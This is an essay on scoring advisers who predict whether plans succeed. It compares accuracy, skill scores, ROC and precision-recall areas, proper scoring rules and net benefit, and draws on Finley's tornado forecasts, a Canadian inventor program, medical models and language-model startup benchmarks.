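Speed and resistance to manipulation are better arguments for the always-skeptical adviser than accuracy is. A constant "no" takes very little time, whereas each Waterloo review took five to seven hours. It is also impossible to manipulate, because no credential or clever presentation will change the answer. Mowshowitz describes the opposite case, an interviewer who hires anyone with the right degree. Once word gets around, he attracts applicants who have the degree and little else.

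Most importantly, an adviser who never endorses may be the best one available. Suppose an adviser can't tell good plans from bad and endorses both at the same rate. The endorsed plans then succeed as often as plans in general. Whether a plan picked at random is worth trying depends on the stakes. If it isn't, neither is an endorsed one, and the best policy is to endorse nothing. But if a random plan is worth trying, the same reasoning leads to endorsing everything.

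Mowshowitz argues that the value of the weatherman in Alexander's essay who never predicts hurricanes depends on how often his rivals' warnings come true. If only 2% do and each warning keeps the port's ships at home, the town does better with a weatherman who tells everybody to sail. If 20% do, Mowshowitz thinks the town should have fired him.

The United States tried something close to this with tornadoes. After 1886 the Signal Corps banned the word "tornado" from its forecasts, according to Corfidi (1999) in *The Birth and Early Years of the Storm Prediction Center*. The chief signal officer believed that the fear caused by a forecast "would eventually be greater than that which results from the tornado itself". Businessmen had also complained that Finley was putting off investors, according to Atlas Obscura's *Until 1950, U.S. Weathermen Were Forbidden From Talking About Tornados*. One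 Weather Bureau official in Oklahoma later claimed that the damp in storm shelters had killed more people than tornadoes had. The ban lasted until 1938, and forecasters issued very few tornado forecasts for another decade.

The officials may have been right about the harm warnings would do. Finley's districts were very large, so even when he was right, most of the people he would have alarmed were in no danger. But the officials could not fairly say that nobody could tell a dangerous day from a safe one, since a tornado was about 30 times as likely after Finley forecast one as after he did not.

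On 20 March 1948 a tornado hit Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma without warning and did more than $10 million of damage. Two of the base's weather officers, Fawbush and Miller, spent the next few days studying what had preceded it. On 25 March they saw a similar pattern and forecast another tornado. It struck that evening and caused $6 million of damage but no injuries, which Corfidi credits partly to the preparations. One success is little evidence of how often such forecasts fail, and the Weather Bureau's first public tornado forecast, in March 1952, failed. But an adviser who never forecast tornadoes could not have protected the base or learned from failed forecasts.

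The defence does not fit the Canadian program, where the analysts could tell better ideas from worse. Even where nobody can, giving the odds is better than always saying "no". Mowshowitz remarks that the guard's rock would be more useful with the probability written on it. A card telling every inventor that about 11% of ideas like theirs reach the market would cost almost nothing, and an inventor's persuasion could not change the figure. Inventors could then weigh the odds against what they stood to lose, and reasonably go ahead if they were risking a few weekends but stop if they were about to mortgage a house.

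### The reputation of harsh critics

People may also think better of skeptics than their record justifies. In 1983 the psychologist Teresa Amabile published two experiments under the title "Brilliant but Cruel". According to *The cruelty incentive* (2023), a summary of this research, she edited book reviews from *The New York Times* to make them positive or negative. Participants rated the negative reviewers as more intelligent and more competent.

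In an earlier pair of experiments, by Amabile and Glazebrook in 1982, people became harsher critics when they felt insecure about their intellectual standing or expected an audience of higher status than their own. Together, the two papers suggest that criticizing makes people look clever, and that some people do it for that reason.

This is weak evidence for a claim about business advice. The participants were judging short pieces of writing about books, without any record of the reviewers' past accuracy. None of them had written the books, whereas someone asking about their own plan is in the author's position and may react quite differently. OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings suggests that people often like praise for their own ideas. An adviser might therefore gain by being harsh about a plan in front of a committee and kind about the same plan in private with its author.

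Harsh critics could seem more competent because they are. Justin Berg tested something close to this in a 2016 study of the circus industry. He asked circus professionals to predict how well new acts would do with audiences, then had a large audience sample judge the acts. Managers, whose job is to choose among other people's ideas, predicted no better than laypeople and underrated the most novel acts in particular. Performers who created acts themselves predicted the success of other people's acts more accurately, but overrated their own.

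Berg suspects that the rewards for harshness lead evaluators to undervalue creative ideas. The circus results are consistent with that, but the managers' role could also explain them. In a follow-up experiment, he found signs that people who spend their time generating ideas are more open to other people's new ideas than people who only evaluate. The managers may therefore have underrated the strangest acts without trying to impress anyone.

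## Scores that correct for the base rate

Many scores can replace raw accuracy. For the 559 Canadian ideas, the analysts beat both fixed advisers on every score below that is defined for those advisers. The size of their lead depends on the score, and so does whether they should have endorsed fewer ideas. This is mainly because each score gives a different weight to a missed success relative to a false encouragement, and these weights are usually unstated.

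### Yes-or-no advice

The formulas in this section use the same four counts as before: correct endorsements (*a* = 45), false encouragements (*b* = 103), missed successes (*c* = 15) and correct rejections (*d* = 396).

| Score | Analysts | Always-skeptical | Always-encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.9% | 89.3% | 10.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sensitivity minus false-encouragement rate | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
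| Heidke skill score | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.38 | undefined | undefined |
| F1 | 0.43 | 0 (precision undefined) | 0.19 |
| F0.5 | 0.35 | 0 (precision undefined) | 0.13 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3.6 | undefined | 1 |

**Balanced accuracy** is the average of the share of successes endorsed (75%) and the share of failures rejected (79.4%). An adviser that always gives the same answer scores 100% on one of these and 0% on the other, so its balanced accuracy is 50% at any base rate.

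**Sensitivity minus the false-encouragement rate** is Peirce's score from 1884, known in medicine as the Youden index. It equals twice the balanced accuracy, minus one, so it always ranks advisers in the same order as balanced accuracy does.

In both, a missed success lowers the score by 1/60 and a false encouragement by 1/499, so one missed success counts as much as 8.3 false encouragements. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that this makes the base rate the implied threshold for endorsement, so an adviser gains, on average, by endorsing any plan with a better chance of success than the base rate. Where 1.9% of startups become very large successes, a startup with a 2% chance would be worth endorsing.

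An adviser can exploit this by endorsing freely, because with so many failures, each extra false encouragement hardly changes the rate. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from an Australian weather research centre, notes that the score approaches sensitivity alone when the event is rare. Stephenson shows that withdrawing a share of endorsements at random lowers the score by the same share.

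**The Heidke skill score** compares an adviser's accuracy with that of someone who hands out the same number of endorsements at random.

- Heidke = (accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy)

Someone who endorsed 148 of the ideas at random would have judged 68.5% of all the ideas correctly on average. The analysts beat that by 10.4 points out of a possible 31.5, for a score of 0.33. An adviser that always gives the same answer scores zero because its accuracy is the same as its chance accuracy. Researchers in other fields call this score kappa.

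**The Matthews correlation** is the ordinary correlation between advice and outcome, with each coded as 0 or 1.

- Matthews = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

A correlation is defined only when both quantities vary. An adviser who gives every venture the same advice has no variation, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. Some software prints 0 in this case, which hides that the correlation is undefined.

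**F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which simplifies to 2a / (2a + b + c). Neither F1 nor Gilbert's first tornado score, a / (a + b + c), counts correct rejections, and the two always rank advisers in the same order. **F0.5** gives precision more weight than sensitivity. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well language models predict which founders will succeed, uses F0.5 because a bad investment costs a venture capitalist more than a missed one.

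Precision is undefined for an adviser who never endorses anyone, although the simplified formula still gives an F1 of zero. This affected VCBench's published results, because DeepSeek-V3 endorsed nobody in one of the six batches of founders. Chen and colleagues had to leave that batch out of the model's average precision, which was the highest of any model at 59.1%, but they counted it as zero in its F0.5.

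An adviser who knows nothing can exploit F1 by endorsing everything. This scores only 0.19 in the Canadian sample but would score 0.67 in a test set with equal numbers of successes and failures. F1 also depends on which outcome the evaluator calls positive. If the task is to detect failures instead of successes, the analysts score 0.87 and the always-skeptical adviser scores 0.94. Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures and found that F1 was the only one that neither gives honest probabilities the best expected score nor keeps statistical performance separate from the consequences of errors.

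An endorsement multiplies the odds of success by the **likelihood ratio**, which is sensitivity divided by the false-encouragement rate. The analysts' endorsements raised those odds from 0.12 to 0.44. Their rejections multiplied the odds by 0.32, the share of successes rejected divided by the share of failures rejected. An always-encouraging adviser's endorsement multiplies the odds by one, leaving them unchanged. The always-skeptical adviser never endorses, so its ratio for endorsements is again zero divided by zero.

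This ratio does not penalize missed successes, so an adviser can raise it by endorsing only near-certainties. An adviser who endorses one plan that succeeds and rejects all the others gets an infinite ratio. An evaluator should therefore report the ratio with sensitivity.

### Where each score would draw the line

The hidden prices become visible when the analysts' grades stay the same and only the line for endorsement moves.

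| Grades endorsed | Accuracy | Sensitivity minus false-encouragement rate | Heidke | Matthews | F1 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **91.4%** | 0.32 | **0.41** | **0.45** | 0.45 | **20.8** |
| A, B | 87.8% | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.39 | **0.46** | 6.5 |
| A, B, C | 78.9% | **0.54** | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 3.6 |
| A, B, C, D | 22.9% | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 1.1 |

Four of the scores are highest when the analysts endorse only A ideas. F1 is highest when they endorse A and B ideas, and sensitivity minus the false-encouragement rate is highest when they endorse A, B and C ideas. An evaluator who chose the Heidke score would tell the analysts to stop endorsing B and C ideas, while one who chose balanced accuracy would tell them to keep endorsing them.

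Endorsing one more plan raises F1 only if the plan's chance of success is more than half the adviser's current F1. For the analysts, that threshold is 22%. About 20% of the C ideas reached the market, so endorsing them lowers the analysts' F1. The threshold for the Heidke score rises with the adviser's skill, from the base rate for an adviser with no skill to 50% for one with perfect skill. At the analysts' Heidke score of 0.33, it is about 24%. Neither threshold depends on what an inventor stands to gain or lose.

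The scores all show the decline in the second survey that accuracy did not. Sensitivity minus the false-encouragement rate fell from 0.54 to 0.20, the Heidke score from 0.33 to 0.15, and the likelihood ratio from 3.6 to 2.4.

### Ratings without a line

An evaluator can score the ratings directly, without choosing a cutoff. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-encouragement rate for every possible cutoff. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a better rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. An adviser who gives every plan the same rating gets 0.5, because every pair is a tie. Åstebro and Koehler report an area of 0.813 for the five grades. For the second survey, the published percentages imply an area of about 0.60.

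The ROC area measures only discrimination, the ability to rate successes above failures. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would lead doctors to advise even the patients at highest risk against advanced surgery, but the ROC area would stay the same. Similarly, the Canadian analysts could have told the A inventors that their chance was 0.7% and the E inventors that it was 0.01%. Every inventor who believed them would have stopped, but the analysts' ROC area would still have been 0.813.

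The precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall. Average precision, the usual summary of the area under the curve, is 0.42 for the Canadian grades. An adviser who rates every plan the same scores 0.107, the base rate.

Mistakes near the top of the list affect average precision far more than mistakes lower down. Suppose the analysts had ranked all 559 ideas without ties. Swapping a failure in first place with a success in second would add 0.0083 to average precision. The same swap at ranks 147 and 148, with 44 successes above them, would add about 0.00003, or about 240 times less. Both swaps would add the same amount to the ROC area. An adviser can therefore do well on average precision by ranking a few obvious winners at the top, even if it ranks the rest carelessly.

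### Probabilities and proper scoring

The **Brier score** squares the gap between forecast and outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. If a plan's true chance is *p* and the adviser states *q*, the expected score is

- p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Lower scores are better, and the adviser can reduce only the last term, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. A score is called proper if, as here, stating a probability other than the true one cannot improve the expected score.

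An adviser with no information about the individual plans gets the highest accuracy by predicting that every plan will fail, but gets the best result on a proper score by giving every plan the base rate as its probability of success. "Always 10.7%" therefore scores better than "always 0%" on the Canadian ideas.

The gap has to be squared because, with the plain average gap, "always 0%" would score 0.107 and "always 10.7%" would score 0.192, so the adviser would again do better by giving every plan a 0% chance. Van Calster and colleagues class the plain average gap as an improper measure.

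The base-rate forecast is also well calibrated, since 10.7% of the plans given a 10.7% chance succeed. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, call such a forecast perfectly calibrated but useless for guiding decisions, because everyone gets the same number. It is the natural zero for a **skill score**:

- Brier skill = 1 − (adviser's Brier score / Brier score of the base-rate forecast)

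To score the Canadian grades this way, an evaluator has to turn them into probabilities. The simplest method is to give each idea the success rate of all the ideas that received the same grade.

| Grade | Ideas | Successes | Probability given | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 20 | 71.4% | 5.71 |
| B | 38 | 9 | 23.7% | 6.87 |
| C | 82 | 16 | 19.5% | 12.88 |
| D | 341 | 14 | 4.1% | 13.43 |
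| E | 70 | 1 | 1.4% | 0.99 |
| All | 559 | 60 | | 39.87 |

The base-rate forecast has a total squared error of 53.56, so the skill is 1 − 39.87/53.56, or 0.26. "Always 0%" has a skill of −0.12, and "always 100%" has −8.3.

The score of 0.26 is too high because the evaluator estimates the probabilities from the same outcomes used to score them, so luck in the sample counts as skill. The effect is small with only five probabilities and 559 ideas. If the evaluator forecasts each idea from the record of the other 558, the score falls to about 0.24.

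A harder test applies the probabilities from 1989–1993 to the ideas from the second survey. The skill is then about −0.01, slightly worse than telling every inventor the base rate. Without the two A-grade ideas that failed after a forecast of 71%, it would be just above zero. Most of the fall from 0.24 must come from changes between the two periods, including the analysts' drift toward the D grade, rather than from luck in the original sample.

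Even the original 0.26 assumes that the analysts turned their grades into probabilities, but they gave inventors only grades. Before researchers told the program its base rate in 1997, the senior analyst had only a rough idea that fewer than 10% of ideas would succeed. Åstebro and Koehler used a statistical model of the analysts' judgments to estimate the probabilities those judgments implied, and found that the probabilities were too high overall and too extreme. They recommend tying each grade to the success rate of past ideas, as in the table above.

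The **logarithmic score**, which is also proper, is minus the logarithm of the probability the adviser gave to what actually happened. The Canadian grades average 0.253 and the base rate 0.341, which again gives a skill of 0.26. Åstebro and Koehler report this skill as a pseudo-R² of 0.257. In the second survey, the skill falls to about zero.

A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to misstate a probability, but an evaluator can still accidentally make an adviser look skilled through the choice of test cases. Suppose half of a test set consists of western US restaurants, 83% of which survive their first year, and the other half of Canadian inventions. An adviser who knows only the two base rates and reads none of the plans gets a Brier skill of 0.52 against the pooled average. The adviser's ROC area is 0.86, higher than that of the analysts who studied each invention for five to seven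 hours. A fair reference for a mixed test set gives each plan the base rate of its own group.

### From an enriched test set to the real base rate

Evaluators often add successes to a test set because a realistic sample would contain too few for reliable measurement. Adding them makes some scores look better even though the adviser hasn't changed. The next table keeps the Canadian analysts' sensitivity at 75% and their false-encouragement rate at 20.6%, and changes only the base rate.

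| Score | Base rate 1.9% | Base rate 10.7% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Sensitivity minus false-encouragement rate | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Heidke | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Matthews | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| F1 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Precision | 6.6% | 30.4% | 78.4% |

The likelihood ratio stays constant, so an evaluator can use it to carry a result over to the real world. VCBench contains 810 successful founders among 9,000, or 9%, whereas the real rate is about 1.9%. In the benchmark, 29.1% of the founders whom the language model GPT-4o endorsed had succeeded. The conversion takes four steps:

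1. The odds of success in the test set were 0.09/0.91, or 0.099, before an endorsement and 0.291/0.709, or 0.410, after one.
2. Dividing 0.410 by 0.099 gives a likelihood ratio of 4.15.
3. The real odds before an endorsement are 0.019/0.981, or 0.0194.
4. Multiplying 0.0194 by 4.15 gives odds of 0.080, which is a probability of 7.4%.

Precision is the number of endorsed successes divided by the number of endorsed plans. When successes become rarer, the numerator shrinks, but the denominator shrinks a little too because it includes those successes. Precision therefore falls by a smaller proportion than the base rate. Scaling it by the change in base rate gives 29.1% × 1.9/9, or 6.1%, which is too low. The error grows with the adviser's precision.

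| Precision at a 9% base rate | Scaled in proportion to 1.9% | Converted through the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 29.1% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| 59.1% | 12.5% | 22.1% |
| 100% | 21.1% | 100% |

The mistake is clearest in the last row. An adviser who endorses only successes has a precision of 100% at any base rate, but proportional scaling would reduce it to 21%.

Some researchers use the shortcut of scaling precision in proportion to the base rate. In *GPTree*, Xiong, Ihlamur and colleagues (2024) built a decision tree out of questions to a language model and tested it on founders with a 9.9% success rate. They say that their precision figures should be divided by 5.5 to match the real world, and report 7.8% for a tree that reached 40.8% in the test. Converting through the odds gives about 11%. Chen and colleagues scaled human investors' precision up in proportion to compare it with the models'. This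 raises the best venture capital firms from 5.6% to 26.5%, while converting through the odds gives 23.2%. They note among their limitations that precision does not scale linearly with the base rate.

The conversion through the odds assumes that only the proportion of successes and failures changes, while the mix of plans within each group stays the same. Flores and colleagues call this label shift. The assumption is plausible for a disease that becomes more common but looks the same in each patient, but it is less safe for business plans. If an evaluator fills a test set with absurd failures, the adviser will reject them easily and the likelihood ratio will be too high for real plans, because those that fail often looked sensible at the start. The assumption is also wrong if the base rate changed because the plans became better or worse.

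The second Canadian survey allows a rough check. At its base rate of 8.6%, the analysts' earlier ratio of 3.6 would give a precision of 25%, but the actual precision was 18%. The program's analysts and clients may both have changed by then, and an evaluator with only the first survey could not have known that the ratio would fall.

### The dispute over imbalanced data

Researchers have argued for about two decades over whether the ROC area is misleading when one outcome is rare. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to choosing scores, repeats the usual objection that when failures are very common, many false encouragements can still produce a low false-encouragement rate, because the rate divides by the number of failures. The guide recommends precision-recall curves for such data.

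*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* supports this with simulated classifiers, including one that did well at the top of its ranking and one that did badly there. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) repeated that comparison in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* and confirmed that the area under the precision-recall curve distinguished the two, while the area under the full ROC curve did not. But they found that plotting the ROC curves showed the difference, because the curves crossed. The area under the left-hand part of the ROC curve, up to a false-encouragement rate of 10%, also distinguished them.

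In their main experiment, Richardson and colleagues tested whether imbalance inflates the ROC area. They simulated three classifiers of differing skill on 10,000 cases, with one success for every 1, 9 or 99 failures, and repeated this 1,000 times. Each classifier's typical ROC area was the same at all three ratios, but its precision-recall area changed drastically. Subtracting the base rate from the precision-recall area, dividing the area by the base rate, or rescaling it did not remove the effect of imbalance, because the size of that effect depends on how good the classifier is.

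*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by mathematical proof. Correcting any one misranked pair of neighbours raises the area under the ROC curve by the same amount, but raises the area under the precision-recall curve more when the pair is nearer the top of the ranking. The choice of measure should therefore depend on where in the ranking mistakes matter, whatever the base rate. The paper recommends the precision-recall area for tasks such as choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests, and the ROC area when missed cases do serious harm or the use is still unknown.

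They also warn that the precision-recall area can favour groups with higher base rates. In a simulation with two groups, where 5% and 1% of cases were positive, choosing model changes by precision-recall area mostly improved the ranking within the 5% group. An adviser on business plans tuned this way could get better at advising founders in industries where success is more common, but improve little for the rest.

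McDermott and colleagues used a language model to help search more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed the area under the precision-recall curve was better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it. Richardson and colleagues trace the advice to a passing remark by Davis and Goadrich, who gave an intuition for it but didn't test it.

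Van Calster and colleagues also see no grounds for calling the ROC area misleading, but they disagree with Richardson and colleagues about using only part of it. They argue that a cut-off such as a 10% false-encouragement rate has no basis in the costs of a decision, and that a partial area no longer has the simple meaning of a chance of ranking a pair correctly.

Other researchers have tried to repair precision instead. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for evaluating models, includes a method by Flach and colleagues that rescales precision and recall against the base rate:

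- Precision gain = (precision − base rate) / [(1 − base rate) × precision]
- Recall gain = (recall − base rate) / [(1 − base rate) × recall]

The Canadian analysts have a precision gain of 0.72 and a recall gain of 0.96. Precision gain equals 1 − 1/(likelihood ratio), so it doesn't depend on the base rate, but recall gain does.

*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects the ROC area for a more practical reason. Its method is for users who must limit the share of positive calls that turn out wrong, which the ROC area does not control. The paper instead maximizes sensitivity under such a limit. If the Canadian program had allowed no more than 30% of its endorsements to fail, it could have endorsed only the A ideas and found 33% of the successes. With a limit of 60%, it could have endorsed the B ideas too and found 48%.

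The evidence is against the claim that imbalance inflates the ROC area. But people who prefer precision have a reasonable concern, since an inventor with a favourable report wants to know the chance of success, which an area of 0.813 doesn't give. Evaluators could resolve much of the dispute by reporting sensitivity, the false-encouragement rate and the base rate, because precision can be calculated from those three numbers.

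### Choosing a score by its consequences

A different approach starts from the decision the advice is meant to improve. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) ask whether the decisions compete with each other, as they do for an investor who can fund only ten startups, and whether the evaluator knows how high the chance of success must be before acting is worthwhile.

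An investor who can fund a fixed number of ventures, such as ten, needs a good ranking, so precision among the top ten is a sensible score. If the number is unknown, the area under the ROC curve can be used instead. An adviser to inventors can endorse any number of ideas, because endorsing one doesn't rule out another. If every inventor required the same minimum chance of success, the evaluator could use net benefit, which subtracts the harm of false endorsements from the gains of correct ones, weighted according to that minimum. But inventors have different amounts to lose and so require different minimums, which means the evaluator needs to average the score over many of them.

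Flores and colleagues show that the familiar scores already contain such averages:

- Accuracy assumes that everyone needs a 50% chance.
- The Brier score gives equal weight to every requirement from 0% to 100%.
- The logarithmic score gives extra weight to requirements close to 0% or 100%.
- The ROC area, for calibrated forecasts, weights the requirements by how often the adviser's own ratings fall there. The adviser's habits then determine how much each kind of error counts.

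Flores and colleagues used a language model to classify the scores used in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At the two conferences outside healthcare, more than half of the relevant papers used accuracy and fewer than 15% used a proper score, although Flores and colleagues think proper scores fit most real uses.

Medical statisticians have criticized the Brier score for weighting all decision thresholds equally, because no doctor would demand 95% certainty before ordering a biopsy. Flores and colleagues propose averaging only over a plausible range of thresholds. They tested this on models that predict breast cancer, where guidelines recommend preventive treatment above a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Of the four models they compared, the one tuned to a 2% threshold had the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for each of the others) but the best score over the range from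 1.66% to 3%.

Suppose that the minimum chance of success the Canadian inventors needed to go ahead was spread evenly between 5% and 40%. The grades' Brier skill would then be 0.35 instead of 0.26, again measured on the same ideas that supplied the probabilities. An adviser who knew only the base rate, and so gave every idea a 10.7% chance, would still score zero. That adviser would always encourage inventors who needed less than a 10.7% chance and always discourage those who needed more.

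This method still gives every missed success the same weight, as Flores and colleagues acknowledge. Equal weighting fits the inventors poorly, because the inventions that reached the market earned very different amounts.

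## When a plan that will probably fail is still worth encouraging

An idea with a C rating in Waterloo had about a 20% chance of reaching the market, so an adviser who predicted that it would fail would usually have been right. But whether the inventor should have gone ahead also depended on how much they stood to gain from success and lose from failure. Similarly, someone with a 5% chance of getting a job may sensibly spend an evening on the application.

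### The break-even probability

Let *G* be how much better off a person would be if the plan succeeded, and *L* how much worse off if it failed, both compared with the best thing she could do instead. If the chance of success is *p*, trying is better on average when

- p × G > (1 − p) × L

which is the same as

- p > L / (G + L)

A plan's break-even probability is the loss from failure divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from success. Suppose a cook is thinking of leaving her job to run a food truck. If the truck fails, she will be $40,000 worse off than if she had stayed, counting the savings she spends and the wages she gives up. If it succeeds, she will be $200,000 better off. Her break-even probability is 40/240, or about 17%. An adviser who puts her chance of success at 30% should expect the truck to fail but, on these figures, should still tell her to go ahead.

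The answer can change while the truck's prospects stay the same. If her employer offers a promotion worth $30,000 over the same period, she has more to lose by leaving and less to gain, so *L* rises to $70,000, *G* falls to $170,000, and the break-even probability rises to 29%.

Neither figure should include money a Waterloo client had spent on the idea before the review, because that money was gone whether the client continued or stopped.

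A person misses out on *G* when an adviser rejects a plan that would have succeeded, and loses *L* when the adviser endorses one that fails. Scoring the adviser by accuracy counts these two errors equally, so it suits only people whose break-even probability is 50%.

### Net benefit

Doctors often recommend treatment for a disease that the patient probably does not have. Van Calster and colleagues describe a common rule of choosing advanced surgery for an ovarian tumour once the chance of cancer reaches 10%. Doctors who follow it accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from several countries gave acceptable thresholds ranging from 5% (19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one) to 40% (three for every two).

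Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, turned this reasoning into a score for prediction models. Their method does not require a price for every outcome, because the lowest probability at which a patient would choose treatment already indicates how she weighs the two errors. With *t* for that threshold and the same four counts as before, the score is

- Net benefit = a/N − (b/N) × t/(1 − t)

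The fraction t/(1 − t) equals L/G, the loss from encouraging a plan that fails divided by the gain from encouraging one that succeeds. At a threshold t of 10%, each false encouragement cancels one ninth of the gain from a correct one.

*Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) traces the idea, which is older than its name, to Peirce. He defined both the score that gave Finley 0.523 and the average profit per prediction. Meteorologists and doctors adopted the score much more readily than the profit measure.

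In medicine, the two fixed policies are "treat none" and "treat all". The always-skeptical adviser is the equivalent of "treat none". This adviser makes no correct endorsements and no false ones, so the score is zero at every threshold, and everyone who follows the advice takes their next-best option. A negative score means an adviser's endorsements leave people worse off, on average, than if none of them had tried.

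The next table applies the formula to the 559 Canadian ideas, as net successes per 100 ideas.

| Break-even probability | Analysts | Always-skeptical | Always-encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.7 | 0 | **8.9** |
| 5% | **7.1** | 0 | 6.0 |
| 10% | **6.0** | 0 | 0.8 |
| 20% | **3.4** | 0 | −11.6 |
| 30% | **0.2** | 0 | −27.5 |
| 50% | −10.4 | **0** | −78.5 |

The bottom row reproduces the analysts' 10.4-point deficit in accuracy. The analysts' advice beats both fixed advisers between about 3.6% and 30.4%. Endorsing everything does best below that range, and rejecting everything does best above it.

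The analysts' verdict makes a difference only to inventors who need a chance of success between 3.6%, the success rate of the ideas the analysts rejected, and 30.4%, the rate for those they endorsed. An inventor who needs only a 2% chance should go ahead even after a rejection, and one who needs 40% should stop even after an endorsement. For inventors within the range, the gain from success is between 2.3 and 26 times the loss from failure. In the second survey the range shrinks to between about 7% and 18%, so the later analysts had useful advice for fewer people.

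Inventors who saw the actual grade could do better than with a yes or no, provided they knew how often each grade succeeded.

| Inventor's break-even probability | Grades on which to go ahead |
|---|---|
| Below 1.4% | All |
| 1.4% to 4.1% | A, B, C, D |
| 4.1% to 19.5% | A, B, C |
| 19.5% to 23.7% | A, B |
| 23.7% to 71.4% | A |
| Above 71.4% | None |

The program's own line between C and D suited inventors who needed a chance of between 4% and 20%.

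Rousson and Zumbrunn found the same advantage in heart disease. Their model predicted death from coronary disease within 30 years for 4,658 people in the Framingham Heart Study, 30% of whom died of it in that time. When each doctor could apply their own threshold to the model's probabilities, the model beat both fixed policies at thresholds from roughly 15% to 50%. They then turned the model into a yes-or-no test with a cutoff of 30.6%, the probability that maximized Peirce's first score. The test's net benefit quickly fell below that of a fixed policy as doctors' thresholds moved away from 30.6%.

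Scoring the skeptic at zero also assumes that not trying is the default. Rousson and Zumbrunn define a second version of net benefit in which "treat all" scores zero, and the same model still comes out best at any given threshold. This version better suits an owner who asks in year five whether to close, because the owner is already running the business.

This applies less well to the inventors because reaching the market often meant losing money. *G* was negative for the inventor of a typical C idea that reached the market, so even certain success would not have justified going ahead in financial terms. Even so, Åstebro and Koehler cite two earlier studies that found the analysts' advice was worth more to inventors than it cost.

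### The same plan with different savings

Suppose two cooks have the same plan for a food truck, with a 30% chance of gaining $200,000 and a 70% chance of losing $40,000. One has $50,000 in savings and the other has $500,000. In dollars, the plan breaks even for both at a 17% chance of success. But failure would take four fifths of the first cook's savings and less than a tenth of the second's.

Economists describe this difference with a coefficient of relative risk aversion. At zero, each extra dollar has the same value to a person, while at one, each doubling of her wealth does, so the value of wealth grows with its logarithm. A person with a coefficient of one would risk losing at most half her wealth on a coin toss that would double it if she won. With a coefficient of two, she would risk losing at most a third.

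If both cooks have a coefficient of one, *G* and *L* become changes in the logarithm of their savings.

| | Cook with $50,000 | Cook with $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Savings after success | $250,000 | $700,000 |
| Savings after failure | $10,000 | $460,000 |
| G (change in logarithm) | 1.61 | 0.34 |
| L (change in logarithm) | 1.61 | 0.08 |
| Break-even probability | 50% | 20% |

The second cook should open the truck and the first should not, so an adviser who gives them the same verdict is wrong about one of them, however good the forecast. A record of endorsements and outcomes would not show the mistake, because it leaves out what each person had to lose.

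The table counts only the cooks' savings as their wealth, which overstates the poorer cook's risk if she could easily return to a paid kitchen. If she can count on $100,000 of future wages, her break-even probability falls from 50% to 27%, so with a 30% chance of success she should go ahead too. An adviser would need to know how easily she could get her job back as well as how much she has saved.

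### Why an investor can say yes and a founder no

The payoffs in the food truck example are modest, and certain once the truck succeeds. Startups backed by venture capital are at the other extreme. In *Dilution vs. Risk Taking*, Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues (2025) assembled records of about 96,000 American venture-backed companies founded between 1987 and 2021, and estimated what each founder received after tax when the company ended or changed hands.

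They found that 84% of founders received nothing at that point. In 74% of cases the founders as a group got nothing, because the company failed or investors took all the proceeds of a poor sale. When the group did get something, an individual founder still had a 38% chance of having left without a share. The average payoff, including zeros, was $7.2 million, and the top 2% of founders received 80% of the total.

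The 84% could be too high or too low. Azevedo and colleagues inferred the 38% from founders who were missing from the ownership tables that companies file before going public, and some of those founders had already sold their shares at a profit. But the commercial databases they used tend to miss failed companies. Founders who receive nothing at exit have also drawn a salary while the company lasted.

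Azevedo and colleagues valued this gamble by calculating the largest pay cut a person would accept to become a founder. About 6.4% of the companies reach an exit each year, so a founder's expected payoff is about $460,000 per year of work. The figures below are for someone with $1 million in assets who could earn $367,212 a year after tax in a job.

| Coefficient of relative risk aversion | Largest acceptable pay cut per year |
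|---|---|
| 0 | $462,719 |
| 0.9 | $77,083 |
| 2 | $35,031 |

All three founders face the same odds and prizes. With the coefficient held at 0.9, people who could earn more elsewhere would accept a larger pay cut, from about $58,000 for someone earning $194,126 to $124,000 for someone earning $1.1 million. The better-paid person can more easily afford to wait for a payoff that may not come.

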